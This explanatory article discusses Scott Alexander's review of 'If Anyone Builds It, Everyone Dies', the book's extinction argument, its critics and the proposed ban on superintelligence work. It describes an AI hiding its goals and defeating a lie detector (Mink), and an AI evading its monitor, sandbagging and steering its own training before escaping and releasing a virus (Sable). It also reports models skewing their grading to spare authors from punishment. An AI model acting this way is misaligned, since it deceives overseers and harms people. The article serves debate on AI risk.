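# Scott Alexander's 2025 review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

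## What is the book, and where did its reviewer stand?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025, when nobody had yet built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, it will kill every human being, and that governments should stop the work before then. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among people who worry about AI, reviewed the book on 11 September. He recommended it to the general public, though he was much less sure of its main claim than Yudkowsky and Soares were.

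### The authors and their claim

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares, its president, worked earlier at Microsoft and Google, according to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Media Kit. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that Yudkowsky first tried to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, but changed course when he saw how hard such a machine might be to control.

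He helped some of the companies he now wants to shut down get started. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Both details come from a September 2025 New York Times profile, which DT Next ran in India as *DoomsdAI*.

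The book has 256 pages and three parts. Part one gives the argument. Part two is a story in which an AI called Sable escapes the company that made it and takes over the world. Part three is about what to do, chiefly halting all work that leads towards superintelligence through an enforced international agreement. A long online supplement is available for readers with particular objections, but Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the printed book to present the whole core argument by itself.

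They define intelligence as the ability to predict what will happen and to steer, which means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem, except those where humans have little room to improve, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful adult can already play perfectly. The New York Times's reviewer accused them of never defining the word. In an October 2025 post, preserved in Scene Wiki's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an archive of his writing, Alexander called that review "remarkably bad" and passed on the correction that the definition is on page 4.

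An observer can't infer a system's goal from its skill at steering. Whether a driver who ends up at the supermarket has steered well depends on whether she wanted groceries or the emergency room. The second term a reader of the book needs is therefore alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A superintelligence without alignment would be extremely good at reaching a goal that nobody had chosen for it.

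The title is shorthand for Yudkowsky and Soares's more careful claim that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything close to today's understanding of how AI works, everyone on Earth will die.

The two conditions mean that the claim does not cover a superintelligence someone builds much later, by other means and with a far better grasp of how such minds work. Under current techniques, a company starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training procedure changes those numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve. Engineers do not write the behaviour line by line, and they cannot simply look at the weights to find out what it will be. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can reliably give a machine its goals this way, and most of their case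 for extinction depends on that.

It also gives no date. The authors distinguish hard predictions about the future, such as when a technology will arrive, from easy ones, and they count the outcome of building superintelligence among the easy ones. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a guest commentary published the same day as the book, the easy prediction is that, by default, people lose control of what they have built. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program, can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of the moves.

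It is less clear how much "anything remotely like" covers. AI methods change every year, and whoever builds the first superintelligence will presumably use the methods of that year. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that forecasts that assume present techniques may greatly overstate the danger, because what matters is whether the techniques of the time will be good enough. The book's wording seems to cover techniques that have improved in ordinary ways and to exempt only those that differ in kind. But the sentence doesn't specify what would count as a difference in kind, so a reader can accept all of it and still think that researchers will develop such techniques in time.

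### The reviewer

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He launched the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021, where he writes about medicine, philosophy, politics and the future. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario describing how AI systems might take over the world within a few years, and has given away money or helped decide who gets it. His review opens in 2024, when he was making grants in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from doing serious harm, and asked MIRI why he should fund it and not somebody else (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Book Review*, 2025).

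All this makes him a friendly reader. He did not need persuading that AI might kill large numbers of people, since he had helped write a scenario about it. In July 2025 he told his readers that advance orders would help the book, if they supported the cause, and before publication he passed on announcements from the team behind it, as Scene Wiki's archive records. He knows the people at MIRI and teases them in the review. He calls MIRI "the original AI safety org", then jokes that the original is not always the best, asking how Mesopotamia is doing these days.

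Alexander is not a neutral reader, and some of his interests could bias him against the book. The book argues that moderate measures against AI risk are close to useless, and he counts himself among the moderates. Later in the review he puts his probability of doom below 25 percent and mentions his good relations with AI companies. He had also argued with Yudkowsky in public before. He judges the book's Sable story as co-author of a different story about the same event.

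Because Alexander already knew the subject, his recommendation is weak evidence that the book would convince someone new to it. His doubts deserve more attention. A critic who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will reject the book's argument at the first step, but Alexander accepts the early steps and stops at a later one, so his objections show where the argument becomes hard to accept even for a sympathetic reader.

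Other people also recommended the book without being convinced of its main premise. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, says in his endorsement for the Media Kit that he is sceptical that AI's current course leads to human extinction, but allows that this may be a failure of his imagination. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a mostly negative review in Asterisk, names Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as recommending the book to general audiences while being much less certain of its main premise. She sees in this a temptation to welcome anything that makes more people think about AI risk, which she resists because "details matter".

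### Incrementalists and MIRI

When Alexander asked his question about funding, MIRI had competition. One rival had "the army of bright-eyed Harvard grads", and another had just recruited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, as a celebrity spokesperson. MIRI said its advantage over them was "moral clarity".

"Moral clarity" is an odd thing for MIRI to offer a funder, who might have expected research results or a plan for the money. Alexander does not define the phrase, but explains it by describing what MIRI's people think everyone else in the field lacks. The review therefore opens with a contrast between MIRI and those he calls incrementalists.

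Alexander counts himself among the incrementalists, who are "uncertain and confused" and want the least bad of the available steps. They expect AI to be an exciting, world-changing technology, with some chance, "5 or 15 or 30 percent", that it turns catastrophically against humanity. They also have a milder fear, that humanity will gradually fade into the background as kings and nobles did in the modern era. They think AI is coming whatever they do, and that delaying it too much may also be dangerous.

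So for now they want to prepare. They try to keep AI companies honest and open about their work, and to help companies they consider responsible, such as Anthropic, stay competitive. They fund research into what goals AI systems have and how those systems interpret commands. They would leave the large decisions until dangerous systems are close enough that people can see the threat clearly and the public supports action.

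Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like the present understanding of AI. The incrementalists' programme addresses that condition, since they hope people will understand AI much better by the time anyone builds superintelligence.

According to Alexander, MIRI finds the whole approach "pathetic". He compares it, as MIRI sees it, to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. MIRI can agree that honest companies, sound regulation and more research are all good things, and still hold that the gains anyone can plausibly achieve are "orders of magnitude" too small. It would immediately ban all capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more able and not merely safer, and let it resume only in some distant future when the prospects looked better.

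Both camps can agree on how large the danger would be and still disagree about what would happen before it. Waiting until the threat is clearer makes sense only if it becomes clearer while there is still time to act. A "warning shot", an AI disaster bad enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive, could make it clearer. MIRI does not think one is likely enough to count on.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum by another worker in AI safety, takes the opposite view. Its "core disagreement" with Yudkowsky and Soares is that there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk between present systems and superintelligence, and that most effort should go into using them. Both positions are forecasts about developments that have not happened yet, and in September 2025 a reader had little except arguments for choosing between them.

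According to Asterisk's reviewer, the more mainstream, incrementalist safety organisations object in turn that MIRI throws away valuable work for the sake of policies that are impossible to carry out and would wreck the world economy if implemented.

### What the percentages mean

Alexander puts MIRI's own estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at "somewhere around 95 - 99%". This is his reading, not a figure that Yudkowsky and Soares published, and he more or less acknowledges this by calling them "kind of cagey" on the subject. Soares told The Times in the summer of 2025 that the probability was "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a report by the news site PanARMENIAN. Yudkowsky gave the New York Times's reporter a figure of 99.5 percent at their first meeting, but by the time of the book he was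 telling the same reporter, "Stop making up these numbers."

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints his reasons from a thread on X, and they are better than that remark suggests. P(doom) is the field's slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI. Yudkowsky objects that this number ought to depend on what people do about the danger, that two people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of the world, and that the number has become a badge, like an astrological sign. Some commenters on LessWrong disagreed. One, who pointed out that Yudkowsky has very strong opinions on the subject, thought it "would be crazy" to talk about the risk of an AI takeover and never give an estimate. Another defended numbers because they are clear and people can check them against one another for consistency.

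The objection about what people do applies to Alexander's contrast. The incrementalists' 5, 15 or 30 percent is an overall forecast that includes whatever precautions people take. The book's claim covers only the case where somebody builds superintelligence with roughly present methods. Suppose a person gives a 95 percent chance of extinction in that case, but also a 50 percent chance that humanity will avoid it, by stopping or by finding much better methods, and thinks that avoiding it removes the danger. Her overall figure is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 percent. In a list of such numbers, she would appear to be about halfway between Yudkowsky and Soares and the moderates, even though she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the technology.

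Some of the gap between 15 percent and 95 percent may therefore come from different expectations about what people will do, rather than about machines. But that can't explain the whole gap, because Alexander's incrementalists think AI is coming whether they like it or not. They are hardly counting on humanity to stop, so their lower figure has to rest on a belief that the work can go well.

Yudkowsky would rather people exchange answers to a different question: what is the least that governments or anyone else could do that would prevent extinction? MIRI's answer is the ban. The incrementalists, as Alexander describes them, do not have an answer yet and plan to be in a better position to give one later.

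## How far does Alexander accept the argument and the takeover story?

Alexander accepts most of the book's argument but dislikes its takeover story. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares explain well why an AI might end up with goals nobody chose, but he disagrees with them about how suddenly such an AI would become dangerous.

### The wrong goals

As Alexander sets out the case for danger, developers do not know how to give an AI a specific goal, and AI is becoming smarter and may at some point be smarter than people. A smarter mind with different goals would then displace humanity. In the part of the review reproduced in *mink*, another page of Scene Wiki's archive, Alexander writes that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly follow this standard case. They spend most of their effort on the claim about goals. He wonders in passing whether that is the step most people doubt, but he thinks the book does "a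 remarkably good job" of it.

The main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever made our ancestors leave more descendants, and it gave people drives, such as hunger, lust and a wish for status, that used to lead to children and now often don't. Many people use contraception, a few take vows of celibacy, and some want to discover quantum gravity or get their next dose of fentanyl. Much of this makes sense in hindsight (founding a billion-dollar company brings status, and status once helped people find mates), but nobody who knew only what evolution selected for could have predicted it. Training an AI similarly rewards behaviour without determining what the system will want. A company might train an AI to follow commands and get one that wants something as remote from that as modern life is from having as many children as possible.

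Even if the AI understood what its makers had intended, that would not help much. People know what evolution selected them for, but hardly any plan their lives around it.

Nina Panickssery, a critic of the book who writes on LessWrong, thinks this analogy is biased. She pointed out that humans are a very successful species and that evolution is far slower and less efficient than any method of training AI. A defender of the book replied that she was measuring success by human standards, and that people who really cared about spreading their DNA could put copies of it into bacteria. Panickssery granted the point about success but added that people are not wildly at odds with evolution either. The analogy does show that an optimising process can produce minds that want something other than its target, but a single case can't show how often this happens or how far off a trained AI's goals would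 be.

Mink is a fictional chatbot whose maker trains it to keep users talking. Yudkowsky and Soares tell its story four times, with a little more going wrong each time. In the version without complications, which they call a toy example, Mink wants just what its training rewarded. Once it is superintelligent, it cages people and makes them chat day and night while expressing constant delight. With one "minor complication", it prefers artificial partners to real ones, so it kills everybody and talks to AIs it has built for the purpose. With a "modest" one, it finds certain strings of nonsense more engaging than conversation, much as opioids affect people, and it spends eternity receiving them. With a "big" one, it likes its partners angry. Nobody could say why, but Alexander says this would be no weirder than the process that gave peacocks their useless tails.

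Mink would hide all this while it was still weaker than its makers. It would say that it wanted good chats with humans, to keep the company happy, and it would try to defeat a lie detector. It might even be sincere, just as a woman who had never heard of opioids would be if she said that she wanted ordinary things and not heroin. So a company could question Mink carefully, get reassuring answers and learn nothing about what it would want once it had more options.

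The four versions are meant to show that a small error in the goal could do great harm. Even the version with no error ends in disaster, because the company asked for engagement and a superintelligence can get it in ways the company never considered. But every version assumes that Mink wants one thing above all else and can never have enough of it.

### From a wrong goal to extinction

Panickssery's main objection was to that assumption. In her first response to Alexander's review, written before she could get the book, she complained that his version of the case leaves out a step. He goes from developers being unable to give an AI specific goals to an AI whose goal involves killing everyone, without explaining how the first leads to the second. Companies train a model on huge numbers of examples and on many separate tasks, each with its own reward. She saw no good reason to think that this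 must produce an agent that directs everything it does toward a single strange goal. She thinks there is some danger, but far less than Yudkowsky and Soares say.

The defender who had brought up the bacteria thought the missing step was straightforward. If developers can't specify the AI's goal, it will have one that isn't quite theirs, and the two goals will conflict. The defender also thought companies have good incentives to train AIs to be single-minded, presumably because an AI that sticks to its aim through a long task is more useful than one that gets distracted.

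The first half of this reply needs more argument. Two people can want different things without either wanting the other dead, and another commenter objected that an approximate copy of a human goal need not conflict with the original. The difference would become a conflict if the AI's goal had no limit, because an AI that always has a use for more energy and material will eventually take what people live on, whatever it is making. In the book's takeover story, humanity could die this way, as a side effect, when waste heat from the AI's factories boils the oceans. Yet an AI with even a faint wish to keep people alive might spare them, since it would give up little by doing so. The defender conceded that the book spends too little time on why an AI would kill everyone rather than most people. Clara Collier writes in Asterisk that safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would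 be able and inclined to dominate the world, but agree much less about extinction.

The half about single-mindedness is harder to dismiss. A review in the newsletter Changing Lanes argued that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things at all. When its author reposted the review, he added a concession based on an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic had models grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgement would get the transcript's author "punished". They judged positively about 74 percent of the time. When the models did the same job with no memory of the first round, and were told that a positive judgement would bring the punishment, the figure fell to 3 percent. The models seem to have cared about something besides accurate grading, though nobody had asked them to. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs develop goals nobody chose. It gives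 less support to the idea that an AI would ruthlessly pursue one goal, since the models apparently wanted to spare somebody.

After reading the book, Panickssery kept her objection and broadened it. In her second review, she argues that the book's main flaw is that Yudkowsky and Soares show various things to be possible in theory and then imply that they will definitely happen.

### How much the doubts add up to

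One can divide the claim that a superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone into five steps: training gives the AI a goal that nobody chose; the AI pursues it single-mindedly; its makers fail to notice or correct this in time; it can defeat everyone who resists, including other AIs; and nobody survives. A reader may have no decisive objection to any one step and still have mild doubts about all of them. If each step is 90 percent likely, the chance of all five is 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 33 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, a reader has to be about 99 percent sure of every step.

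This arithmetic wrongly treats the steps as independent. An AI clever enough to hide its goals from its makers is probably also clever enough to defeat them. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the problem is very hard and each step is 95 percent likely, and a one-in-three chance that it is easier and each step is 50 percent likely. Each step is still 80 percent likely overall, but the chance of all five is now 53 percent rather than 33, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The number of steps is also a matter of choice, and a critic can always lower the overall probability by splitting a step in two.

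The same reasoning works against optimists. For a race to superintelligence to end well, several things have to go right, and *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which answers a critique by the philosopher Will MacAskill, doubts that anyone can be more than 90 percent confident in all of them. That would leave at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares are not arguing for 10 percent. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who thinks the danger is small, denies that they are asking readers for more than 90 percent confidence either. This is hard to reconcile with their sentence saying that everyone on Earth will die, although that sentence gives no percentage. Doubts about the chain greatly weaken the case for near certainty, but they do much less to weaken the view that the risk is serious. Even the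 33 percent is higher than Alexander's own estimate for AI overall.

Alexander explains his estimate partly by a habit he thinks nearly everyone has, rather than by multiplying figures together. People are always hearing that some disaster is coming, from falling fertility, dying bees or the victory of the wrong political party, and non-experts can't work through each case. The people raising the alarm add that nobody can be more than 90 percent sure the warning is wrong, and that even a 5 or 10 percent risk would justify changing everything. In practice people shrug, pay some attention to the problem and wait for firmer evidence.

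Alexander thinks the habit is mostly sound. Without it, he says, humanity would have made drastic changes dozens of times to prevent disasters that never came. Alarm about overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a serious global response would have been far worse. But the habit has also failed badly. When Covid was still confined to China, it was obvious that it would spread, yet the media kept calling the worry speculative.

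Alexander has no patience for the reasons people give when asked to justify shrugging off the argument. He calls these "insane moon arguments", such as the claims that nobody is ever allowed to say something will destroy humanity, or that nobody can assert anything without mathematical proof. He is equally impatient with the older objections that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer these with accounts of ingenious hacking, but Alexander thinks the only reasonable answer now is "lol", since investors will compete to build the factories.

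Alexander takes the habit of dismissing alarms seriously as an objection. He suggests that a convincing book would spend less time on why alignment is hard and more on why people should not treat AI like the other alarms. His own answer is that there is more reason to worry about AI than about sperm counts, and that we should prevent a superintelligence that could easily outwit us, because reacting afterwards would be too late. He admits that this is "wishy-washy". He imagines a sceptic telling him that he took up AI in his twenties, when everyone needs a crusade, and now dismisses other people's crusades because he already has one.

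The record of false alarms is a good reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't establish how much the specific arguments about AI should raise it. Alexander doesn't work that out, so his "sub-25%" states his opinion without giving steps that a reader could check.

### The Sable story

The middle of the book tells how one AI might do it. A company called Galvanic has built Sable, which reasons mostly in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than in words. Sable also has what Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law", meaning it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic sets it to work on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling, quotes the book's figures. Sable produces a hundred vectors a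 second on each chip, or more than a trillion in total. If each was worth only one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to get through them.

Galvanic is fairly careful. It has told Sable not to try to improve itself, and it uses a smaller AI to monitor Sable for signs of this. But improving itself would help with the mathematics, so Sable's thoughts keep drifting towards the nearest thing the rules allow. Eventually it is thinking in what amounts to a different language, in which it can consider escape without triggering the monitor. While solving the problems, Sable also repeats the thoughts it wants its successors to have, because Galvanic will train it further on its answers and that training will strengthen those thoughts too. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics,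 but holds back to avoid attention.

Galvanic later releases a weaker version to the public with the same tendencies. Copies of this version find each other, steal Sable's weights and run them on computers rented with stolen cryptocurrency. Some people help because they believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a light cold but gives those infected an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Humanity gives AI enormous computing power to search for cures and puts it to work across the economy. Sable uses the computing power to work out how to make a smarter successor that shares its goals. Sable then becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people.

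### Alexander's complaint

Alexander thinks the Sable story sounds like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", and each twist gives readers another chance to decide that it all sounds crazy. He says he joined the team behind *AI 2027* because it had found a way to tell such stories that was closer to *The Martian* than to *Star Wars*. In that scenario, an AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing and stays that way. Its makers release it for the usual reasons companies release AIs, and people gradually hand it control of the economy because it makes economic sense. He calls the story "boring" and means it as praise.

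Alexander has a more serious complaint about parallel scaling. He found it plausible enough, though he didn't think anything like it existed in September 2025. But it replaces the world moderates expect, where many competing AIs improve over years, with the one MIRI expects, where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a method is likely, he says, this is their real disagreement with everyone else and they should argue for it at length. If they don't, he can't see why they included it, except "to rig the game in their favor".

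That is a fair demand, though the book partly answers it by describing Sable's training method as new, "like all new methods every time". Companies do keep adopting methods whose effects they can't foresee, so a story in which nobody invented anything would also be unrealistic. This justifies having some surprise in the story, but it doesn't show that the surprise would be large enough to get an AI past every safeguard in a night.

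Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares do expect a sudden jump. He has argued with them about it before and says he still doesn't understand why they think so, so he refers readers to MIRI's essay on the "sharp left turn", its name for a point when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not. Panickssery and the defender who answered her also think such a turn is less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

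### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

The jump in the Sable story is smaller than Alexander's summary of MIRI's view suggests. Sable is not superintelligent when it escapes, and it puts off improving itself because it isn't sure it could control what it would become. Its takeover requires a pandemic and a long period in which people come to depend on AI. The sudden change comes in those sixteen hours, when Sable goes from an AI its makers can supervise to one that successfully deceives them.

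Without that night, Galvanic would probably see clumsier attempts first. Each would be one of the opportunities Buck Shlegeris had in mind in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. Collier expects a wide range of abilities at which AIs surpass human experts but still can't take over the world alone. What happens in that range depends on what people and other AIs do. She argues that humanity loses in *AI 2027* for believable human reasons and could have done otherwise. She thinks this makes it a very different kind of story from one in which nobody could have succeeded.

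Max Harms, replying in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, found Collier's review disappointing but thought Alexander had done a reasonable job of probing the disagreements without losing sight of the big picture. Other defenders say the book is about an AI that is more capable than all of humanity combined, or could make itself so, and that building one would be fatal whether it took a year or fifty. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view and would expect the AI companies to waste any extra time.

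That defence requires a further premise. Slow progress gives people weaker systems to learn from, so anyone who remains nearly certain of extinction must also believe that the lessons won't carry over to stronger systems, or that people won't act on them. Either could be true, but saying that companies would waste the time is a prediction about people, and it would be odd to make it with 95 percent confidence. Takeover could be a serious risk even without a sudden jump, as Alexander's own scenario illustrates.

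AI in Context's 40-minute video version of the story removes most of what Alexander objected to. Its Sable reasons in tokens, the fragments of words that current language models produce. It runs as many separate copies rather than one enormous mind, and it retrains itself directly, whereas the book's Sable nudges its later training. The makers say they wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, and that they did not intend to criticize the book's realism.

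The plot still works with these changes, so it doesn't depend on parallel scaling, but they make the AI easier to stop. The copies now have to cooperate, and some of Alexander's readers doubted that they would, since two copies of the chess engine Stockfish play to beat each other. An AI that reasons in words also leaves a record that its makers can read, unless it learns to disguise its thoughts. The retold Sable can escape only if someone at Galvanic fails to read that record, misunderstands it, or reads it and continues anyway.

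## What does the review make of the proposed ban on AI development?

Yudkowsky and Soares would stop companies like Galvanic from building an AI like Sable at all, so that nobody's survival depends on whether a company's staff correctly read an AI's record of its reasoning. Alexander calls their plan "more-or-less lifted from the playbook for dealing with nuclear weapons". The comparison implies that governments have tried similar measures before, but it isn't an endorsement, because Alexander's own camp would put off decisions this large until the danger is clearer. In July 2026 he did support a deal between the United States and China to control AI chips, though with a different aim from the book's.

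### The terms

The book proposes a treaty among the leading powers, which other countries would then join. Members would move all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs to places where observers from several countries could monitor it. It would be illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without oversight. For comparison, companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to calculate the number of chips needed to build a deadly AI, so they would set the limit low.

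Limiting chips would not be enough for long, since better methods let people train an equally capable AI with fewer chips. The book therefore also proposes making it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques.

To explain enforcement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a nuclear-armed country that thinks the fear of AI is childish and starts building a data centre to push AI further. They think the treaty's members should say the data centre terrifies them, ask the country not to build it, and invite it to join on equal terms. If it goes ahead, they should destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if the country threatens nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky had proposed much the same in an earlier article for Time, and some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He says he meant that governments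 should risk nuclear retaliation, not use nuclear weapons themselves.

Under the book's proposal, leaders would first announce that they were open to a treaty, and no country would be asked to stop alone and fall behind.

### Does the argument require a ban?

If a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, then nobody should be allowed to build one, and a national law would not be enough, because one built abroad would kill people at home too. But the case for the book's ban also assumes that nothing milder would work and that humanity would be better prepared when the ban ended than when it began.

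Clara Collier attacks the first in Asterisk, arguing that the chip limit depends on MIRI's particular picture of the danger, in which a single AI escapes the control of people and other AIs and improves its own code so well that the amount of hardware hardly matters. In that case even a small cluster is frightening, but it is much less so if AIs improve gradually. Her argument weakens the case for a limit of eight chips more than the case for treaties in general. Someone who expects gradual progress could still want an international limit on AI, but a much higher one.

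Will MacAskill disputes both premises. He thinks the ban is extremely unlikely to happen and distracts from technical and political work that people could be doing now. He also thinks it could do harm if governments carried it out badly. Stopping the leading developers would give the others time to catch up, so more of them would be competing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent, and he favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many measures that each help a little. When a defender of the book accused him of staking humanity's future on a single plan, he replied that the accusation applied more to the book than to him.

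MacAskill wants governments to monitor computing power, and he has argued for slowing down any period in which AIs rapidly improve AI. So the disagreement is about whether partial measures can together be enough. One reader asked him how such measures would ever delay dangerous AI by several decades or produce an AI that doesn't kill everyone, and why they couldn't include proposing a plan that would actually work. MacAskill asked how Yudkowsky and Soares could be confident that all the other work, including research aided by AIs near human level, would make no real difference.

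Each side's preference makes sense given its own estimate of the risk. Suppose a campaign for a ban has a 5 percent chance of success, and success would remove the danger completely. For someone who puts the risk at 95 percent, the campaign reduces it by almost 5 percentage points. If she thinks the smaller measures would only bring the risk down to 94 percent, they reduce it by one point. For someone who puts the risk at 15 percent and thinks the smaller measures would bring it down to 10, those measures reduce it by five points and the campaign by less than one.

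People could also pursue both, unless one gets in the way of the other, which MacAskill thinks has already happened. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and was annoyed by what seemed such a dumb idea. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's article in Time was largely to blame. We can't know from one conversation how many donors the same message has brought in.

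### Could anyone enforce it?

The record of nuclear arms control is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. But by the book's argument, a ban on superintelligence would be useless if it failed even once.

The great powers would also have to give up more under the ban than they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so mostly other countries had to give something up, whereas a ban on advanced AI would bind the leaders first. Private companies are building advanced AI because they expect it to make them rich, while there is little money in nuclear weapons. And inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's other secrets, but checking what a data centre is computing might reveal a great deal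 about the country's spying or industry.

A writer with a national security background, who picked up the book because of Alexander's review, thinks a treaty can't do what Yudkowsky and Soares ask. That writer's review, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, compares their proposal to warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war on your street and then asking the homeowners' association for a stern resolution. It also cites the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which outlawed war a decade before the Second World War, and the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations commission would have supervised all nuclear projects before the United States destroyed its bombs. The book never mentions the Baruch Plan, which failed in what the reviewer considers much better circumstances than today's.

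The comparison to a homeowners' association is slightly unfair, because the treaty could be enforced with air strikes. Those might work against a small country, but nobody could bomb the United States or China into compliance without unacceptable harm. The treaty would hold between those two only as long as each government believed that a superintelligence would kill its own people, whoever built it. That belief would give them a reason to accept a ban that the Soviet Union lacked in 1946, when having its own atomic bomb seemed likely to make it safer. When asked on LessWrong for a better solution, Alexander had none, and he suspected that with more realistic politics the book might have been called "Everyone's Going to Die".

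### MIRI's draft

The book leaves most of the ban's details open. In November 2025, members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team supplied them in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their proposed ban has no fixed end date and would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would begin with the United States and China and is meant, among other things, to buy time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds.

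The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. It would require developers to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and it would ban runs above 10²⁴. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³. The 10²⁴ limit is less than a tenth of what was used to train GPT-4, the first of about thirty models that companies had trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. A well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of about that size.

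These limits are more consistent with one another than the small number of chips might suggest. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training uses 40 percent of that, someone with a hidden cluster of about sixteen, just under the limit, could break the reporting rule at 10²² FLOP in about eighteen days, but would need about five years to train a forbidden model at 10²⁴. Linking several hidden clusters or finding a more efficient way to train would shorten that time, so the draft restricts research into decentralised training and into methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed.

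Under the draft treaty, members could demand inspections at short notice, and whistleblowers would have protected channels. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to pursue superintelligence. That clause addresses a known weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea joined and then left before building a bomb. The clause still relies on the departing country to cooperate. The draft allows cyber and military attacks, but only in an emergency or when other methods have failed, and requires them to stop once the dangerous work stops.

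Scher and colleagues (2026, July version) think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will to adopt it does not exist. MIRI expects countries to reach such an agreement in stages, starting with promises not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and notes that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis.

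In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It has not become law. An American law alone would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who insist that a ban in one country does not protect its people from superintelligence built elsewhere.

### What would it cost?

Collier gives no estimate of the economic damage that mainstream safety organisations expect from MIRI's policies. The damage depends a good deal on what the ban still allows. MIRI's draft explicitly permits narrow uses of AI in medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The world would mainly lose the benefits of more advanced general AI, along with much of the money already invested in building it. If AI is as powerful as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, those benefits include cures and wealth on a scale nobody has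 seen.

A 5 to 30 percent risk of catastrophe could still make a large economic loss worth accepting, but the threat to bomb data centres is harder to justify. Imagine that striking a nuclear-armed country's data centre carries a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, while leaving it alone carries a 20 percent chance of producing a superintelligence. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone sees a 19 percent chance of extinction from leaving it alone, and will probably order the strike. Someone who is only 15 percent sure sees a 3 percent chance, and has to weigh it against the 10 percent chance of a war that would kill a vast number of people, though probably not everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strike on the ground that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons, but the decision also depends on how likely each is to do so.

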